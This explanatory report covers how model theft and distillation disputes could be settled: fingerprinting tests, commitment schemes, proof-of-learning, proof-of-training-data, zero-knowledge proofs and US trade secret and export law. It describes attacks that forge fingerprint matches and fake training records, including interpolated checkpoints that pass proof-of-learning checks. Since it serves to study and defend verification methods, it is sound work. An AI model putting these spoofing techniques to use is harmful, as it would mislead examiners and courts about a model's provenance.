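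Other frauds use a genuine model and misleading questions. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studied these frauds on image classifiers. In one kind of fingerprint, an honest owner slightly alters pictures until its own model and modified copies of it mislabel them in a planned way, while independent models do not. A dishonest owner can instead look for changes that fool as many models as possible, because pictures that fool one model often fool others.

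The researchers tried this on Rekognition, Amazon's commercial image-analysis service, which had no connection to their model. The table shows the results for one fingerprinting method.

| Model and test | Planned wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Highest-scoring independent model, honest test | 21% |
| Lowest-scoring altered copy, honest test | 36% |
| Amazon's model, rigged test | 68% |

Amazon's innocent model therefore looked more like a copy than a real copy did. Generating the rigged pictures took about nine minutes, not counting training the helper models. The researchers did not need to query Amazon's model to make them, so an accuser could prepare such a test before the accused model existed.

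Similar tricks can work on language models. Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025), in *SELF*, attacked HuRef, a fingerprint that combines a model's weights with a sample of input tokens. They raised the similarity between two unrelated models, Llama 2-7B and Qwen1.5-7B, from 28% to 95% by searching for suitable tokens. With REEF, which compares activations, an accuser would only have to choose texts that produce a high score. Llama 2-7B and the unrelated Mistral-7B scored 0.20 on one public dataset and 0.68 on another.

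An accuser could also abuse Wu and colleagues' multiple-choice test by strengthening its misleading strings until they work on unrelated models too.

### Fixing the test in advance

An owner can rule out many of these frauds by making a commitment. It puts its weights, test questions, planned answers, scoring rule and threshold in a file, adds a long random number, and publishes the file's hash with a trusted date. Nobody can work out the contents from the hash, but any later change to the file would produce a different hash. A fair test could then go as follows:

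1. The owner publishes the commitment before the suspect model exists.
2. When a dispute arises, the owner gives the file to a neutral examiner, who checks it against the hash.
3. The examiner tries the questions on many independent models that the owner did not choose.
4. If none of them matches, the examiner puts the questions to the suspect through an ordinary customer account.

The third step is necessary because an early date does not stop an accuser from committing to questions that match almost any model. Suppose a rigged set matches a share r of independent models, and the examiner rejects the set if it matches any of n control models. The chance that it passes this check and then matches an innocent suspect is

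r × (1 − r)ⁿ

| Share of independent models that match (r) | Chance of a successful false claim with 20 control models |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 2 million |
| 10% | 1.2% |
| 5% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 0.8% |

The accuser can't do better than about 1.8% with 20 control models, or about 0.4% with 99, whatever r is. Both limits assume the suspect is no more similar to the owner's model than the controls are, so the controls should include capable models trained on similar data.

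The control models offer little protection without the early date. Liu and colleagues point out that an accuser who can query the suspect first can tune the questions to match only that model. An accuser who knows the control models can also tune the questions to fail on them, so the examiner should keep the control models' identities secret and limit how many claims anyone can bring. The examiner should also ask for every commitment the accuser has made, because someone who secretly registered 100 sets of questions, each with a 1% chance of matching an innocent model, would have a 63% chance of at least one match.

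Another solution is to limit the accuser's control over the questions. Liu and colleagues suggest having the examiner generate them from the owner's committed weights after a dispute begins. In *iSeal* (2025), only the judge holds and sends the secret prompts, which also makes it harder for the rival to learn them and train its model to evade them. In *FIT-Print*, Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) make the owner alter its test pictures until its model's outputs match a signature fixed beforehand. The examiner then compares the suspect's outputs with that signature instead of with the owner's model. They report that this stopped every false claim they tried, but their main experiments were on image models.

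Even honest researchers can make a test look better than it is by choosing a threshold after seeing the results. *SELF* reports 99.6% accuracy for its fingerprint on a benchmark of 65 models, using a threshold of 24. The researchers had tried thresholds from 22 to 33 on the same benchmark and found that 24 worked best. Accuracy stayed above 99% for thresholds from 22 to 26, so the choice probably made little difference here. In a dispute, though, an examiner should fix the threshold before testing the suspect model.

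Owners have to take these precautions early. In 2023, Liu and colleagues knew of no existing model with a timestamped commitment. An owner without one can still use dated backups or records held by a hosting firm, though a rival can challenge these more easily.

### Showing where a model came from

An accused developer can offer its own history as evidence. The most useful records are the starting weights, the training data and its order, the code, and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, turned such records into a formal test. The examiner loads a checkpoint, repeats the next k training steps with the listed data, and compares the resulting weights W′ with the next saved checkpoint W. The segment passes if

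distance(W′, W) < δ

The tolerance δ is necessary because the same calculation gives slightly different results on different hardware. To save time, the examiner re-runs only some segments, usually those where the weights changed most.

A thief can exploit that tolerance. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) described the first attack, which alters training data slightly so that a false record passes. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) found that this attack worked only for certain settings, which the examiner could change, and presented a more reliable attack that needs less computation. In this second attack, the thief draws a straight line from random starting weights to the stolen ones, saves many points along it as checkpoints, and claims to have trained with an extremely low learning rate (the setting that controls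 how far each step moves the weights).

Suppose a single weight has to go from 0 to 10, and δ, the largest difference the examiner allows, is 0.05. With almost no training, the thief can save 1,000 checkpoints, each 0.01 above the last. When the examiner repeats a segment, the weight hardly moves, so the result differs from the next checkpoint by about 0.01 and passes. In a second attack, the thief includes five genuine but very large updates in each pass through the data, so an examiner who checks only the five largest updates misses the fake ones.

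Fang and colleagues stopped the first attack by making the tolerance depend on how far the weights moved. In the example, the re-run barely moves the weight, so the allowed error is close to zero and the segment fails. They also tried and failed to construct real training steps that lead to a stolen model with less computation than training it. But they concluded that nobody can currently prove the method secure, and they ran their experiments on small image models.

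### Tying the weights to the data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a stricter test, called proof-of-training-data. Before training, the developer hashes every item in the dataset and combines the hashes with a random number to produce a seed. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. A thief therefore can't choose starting weights close to the stolen ones, and changing even one document would give completely different starting weights and data order.

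The examiner then checks whether each checkpoint has "memorized" the data that the developer says came just before it:

memorization = average loss on text left out of training − loss on the training passage

If a model's average loss on text it was not trained on is 3.2 and its loss on a passage is 2.9, its memorization of that passage is 0.3. In genuine training, this number peaks at the first checkpoint after the model has seen the passage and then fades. Checkpoints that a thief has made by interpolating between two models do not show this pattern. A thief also cannot easily attach stolen weights to the end of a genuine training run, because the stolen model would show no memorization of the run's earlier data and the weights would jump where the two were joined.

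Checking 1% of the data this way takes about 1.3% as much computing as the original training. For the middle estimate of Kimi K3's main run, that would be about 36 to 85 B300 chips running for 90 days, plus the computing needed to repeat any suspicious segments. Storage could also be a burden, since each K3 checkpoint would take up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits per weight, although developers already save checkpoints routinely.

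The method is better at answering an accusation of copying weights than one of distillation. The examiner can search the declared data for answers that appear in the owner's logs, but the developer may have left them out. Choi and colleagues caught some undeclared data by repeating segments of the training run, but they acknowledge that their tests would miss a modest amount added in a few places, such as a small set of the owner's answers. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, which developers now use extensively.

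Choi and colleagues tested it on a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights and on Pythia models with up to 1 billion, but did not test combinations of attacks. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed scaling proof-of-learning to large models as an unsolved problem, and there appears to be no public record of a frontier developer using either method. A company that did not set up its seed this way can't do so afterwards. It can still produce ordinary dated checkpoints and logs, which would be expensive to fake convincingly but do not provide the same protection.

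### Comparing two models without publishing them

The most practical solution is for both companies to give their weights to an examiner they both trust, who publishes only the result. The examiner could run the weight tests on an isolated machine and erase both files afterwards. Choi and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for training records, in which the developer hands over only hashes until the examination starts.

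The rival might submit a model it didn't steal and keep selling the stolen one, so the examiner has to put fresh questions to both the submitted weights and the public service and check that the answers come from the same model. To look for a private teacher model, the examiner would also need records of what ran on the rival's internal servers.

Secure hardware could reduce the need to trust a person. Some processors can run an agreed program in protected memory and sign a statement of which program they ran. Both companies could send encrypted weights to such a machine and have it release only the similarity score. They would still have to trust the chip's maker and inspect the program. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison of two secret frontier models, or an estimate of its cost.

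A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove a statement about a secret file without revealing the file. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to its weights before an auditor chooses some text, then proves how well the committed model predicts that text. The table gives how long it takes to prove the main calculations.

| Size of model | Time to produce the proof |
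|---|---|
| 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights | 41 to 59 seconds |
| 13 billion weights | 131 seconds |

Checking a proof for a 512-token text takes less than half a second. An accused company could use a system like this to take the training-order test without revealing its weights. But at 512 tokens per proof, a 20-million-token test on a 13-billion-weight model would take about 59 days of continuous proving, and frontier models are far larger.

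Proving how a company trained its model is much harder. Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by proving only what the finished model does. They cite an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes to prove each training step of VGG-11, an image model. Even if each step were no harder to prove, the 18,000 steps in Choi and colleagues' small GPT-2 run would take more than six months.

Some proposed proofs would come closer to what an innocent developer needs. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which a developer commits to its data and weights and proves that training on that data produced those weights. Auditors can then ask questions about the secret data, possibly including whether it contains particular answers from the owner's model. *ZKPROV* (2025) links a model's answers to a committed dataset without revealing the data or the weights.

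An owner can use the same kind of mathematics to protect a planted mark. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) describes a system that proves a model responds to a secret trigger without disclosing the trigger. But producing the proof requires running the suspect model's weights, so an owner could do this alone only if those weights were public.

### What a US court would ask

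Technical evidence can show that two models are related, but a court must also decide whether the rival broke the law. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, the owner must first show that it had a trade secret, which is valuable information that was not generally known and that the owner took reasonable steps to protect. Private weights on a guarded server should qualify, unlike weights that anyone can download.

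The owner must then show that the rival obtained the secret by improper means, such as theft or electronic espionage, or disclosed or used it unlawfully. A company that got the weights from someone else can also be liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that they were stolen. The statute does not count independent derivation or reverse engineering as improper. A rival that can show it trained its own model from scratch, without the owner's secrets, therefore has a complete defense to this claim.

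In a civil case, the owner has to persuade the court that its account is more likely than not. If the odds of theft were 1 to 100 before the evidence, the evidence as a whole would need a likelihood ratio above 100. A strong weight match could easily exceed that ratio for the claim that one model descends from the other. Distillation into a model with fresh starting weights could not explain the match. If the owner had never released or licensed the weights, few innocent explanations would remain, except that the owner might have copied the rival.

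The law also covers a thief who uses stolen weights only to privately train another model on the stolen model's outputs, because using a secret can be unlawful even if the final product contains no copy of it. Proving that use would probably depend on the rival's internal records. A US court can order a company to hand over such records under confidentiality rules and penalize it for refusing, but it has much less power over a company with no people or property in the United States.

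### Where distillation falls

Distillation that violates an owner's terms of service is a harder legal question. *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?*, from the newsletter Legal Layer, argues that the right to reverse-engineer a product belongs to someone who holds the product without restrictions, whereas a customer of an AI service has agreed not to use its answers to build a competing model. On this view, knowingly breaking that promise defeats the reverse-engineering defense, and using fake accounts makes the conduct look more like espionage.

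The closest precedent in trade secret law is *Compulife v. Newman*, in which a competitor used bots to collect tens of millions of insurance quotes from a public website. Each quote was free, but the courts treated the underlying database as a trade secret and held the competitor liable. The decision was affirmed in 2024. The bots' collection of quotes resembles what Anthropic says rivals did when they used fraudulent accounts to collect millions of exchanges with its models.

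Legal Layer acknowledges a serious weakness in this comparison. The bots copied a database record by record, whereas a distiller learns how a model behaves by observing its answers, which is close to the usual meaning of reverse engineering. Congress deliberately protected reverse engineering, so a court might decide that a company's terms of service can't remove that protection. The owner would then have a claim for breach of contract but not for theft of a trade secret. No court appears to have ruled on the question.

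Copyright is unlikely to help the owner much, because US law protects works by human authors and OpenAI's terms assign the rights in ChatGPT's answers to the user. Prosecutors might have a better case under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorized access to computers. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* suggests this law may fit the use of fraudulent accounts more directly than trade secret law does, but notes that the United States would struggle to enforce an indictment against people in China.

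In all these cases, how the rival got its material matters more than how closely the models resemble each other. Apple's trade secret suit against OpenAI, filed in July 2026, is an example of such a claim, though it concerns hardware designs. Apple alleges that departing engineers took confidential designs, partly by exploiting a login flaw. OpenAI denies the accusation. An AI developer that suspects theft would similarly want access logs, messages and witnesses to support its comparison of the models.

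### When a government acts on secret intelligence

A government can penalize a company without proving theft in court. The US Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of foreign organizations that need a license to receive certain American goods and technology. A Just Security article that favors listing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax describes the standard for adding a company as "relatively low".

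| Decision | What the decision-maker must conclude | Does the accused see the evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Civil judgment for the owner | Its claim is more likely true than not | Yes, or at least its lawyers do |
| Criminal conviction | Guilt beyond reasonable doubt | Generally yes |
| Entity List | "Reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts | Not necessarily |

The department also differs from a court in asking whether a company has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. It does not have to decide whether distillation is theft, or whether one model descends from another. Zhipu AI, now known as Z.ai, has been on the list since January 2025 because the department concluded that the company's AI work was helping to modernize China's military.

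A government may have good reasons to act before it could win a trial, and intelligence agencies may know things that no test of a model would reveal. But outsiders can't use a listing to settle a technical dispute, because they can't examine the evidence or hear the company's answer to it. An agency or company that has to keep its logs secret for now could still publish a dated hash of them. If it later released the logs, others could confirm that nobody had changed them since that date, though they would still have to judge whether the logs were genuine when they were hashed.
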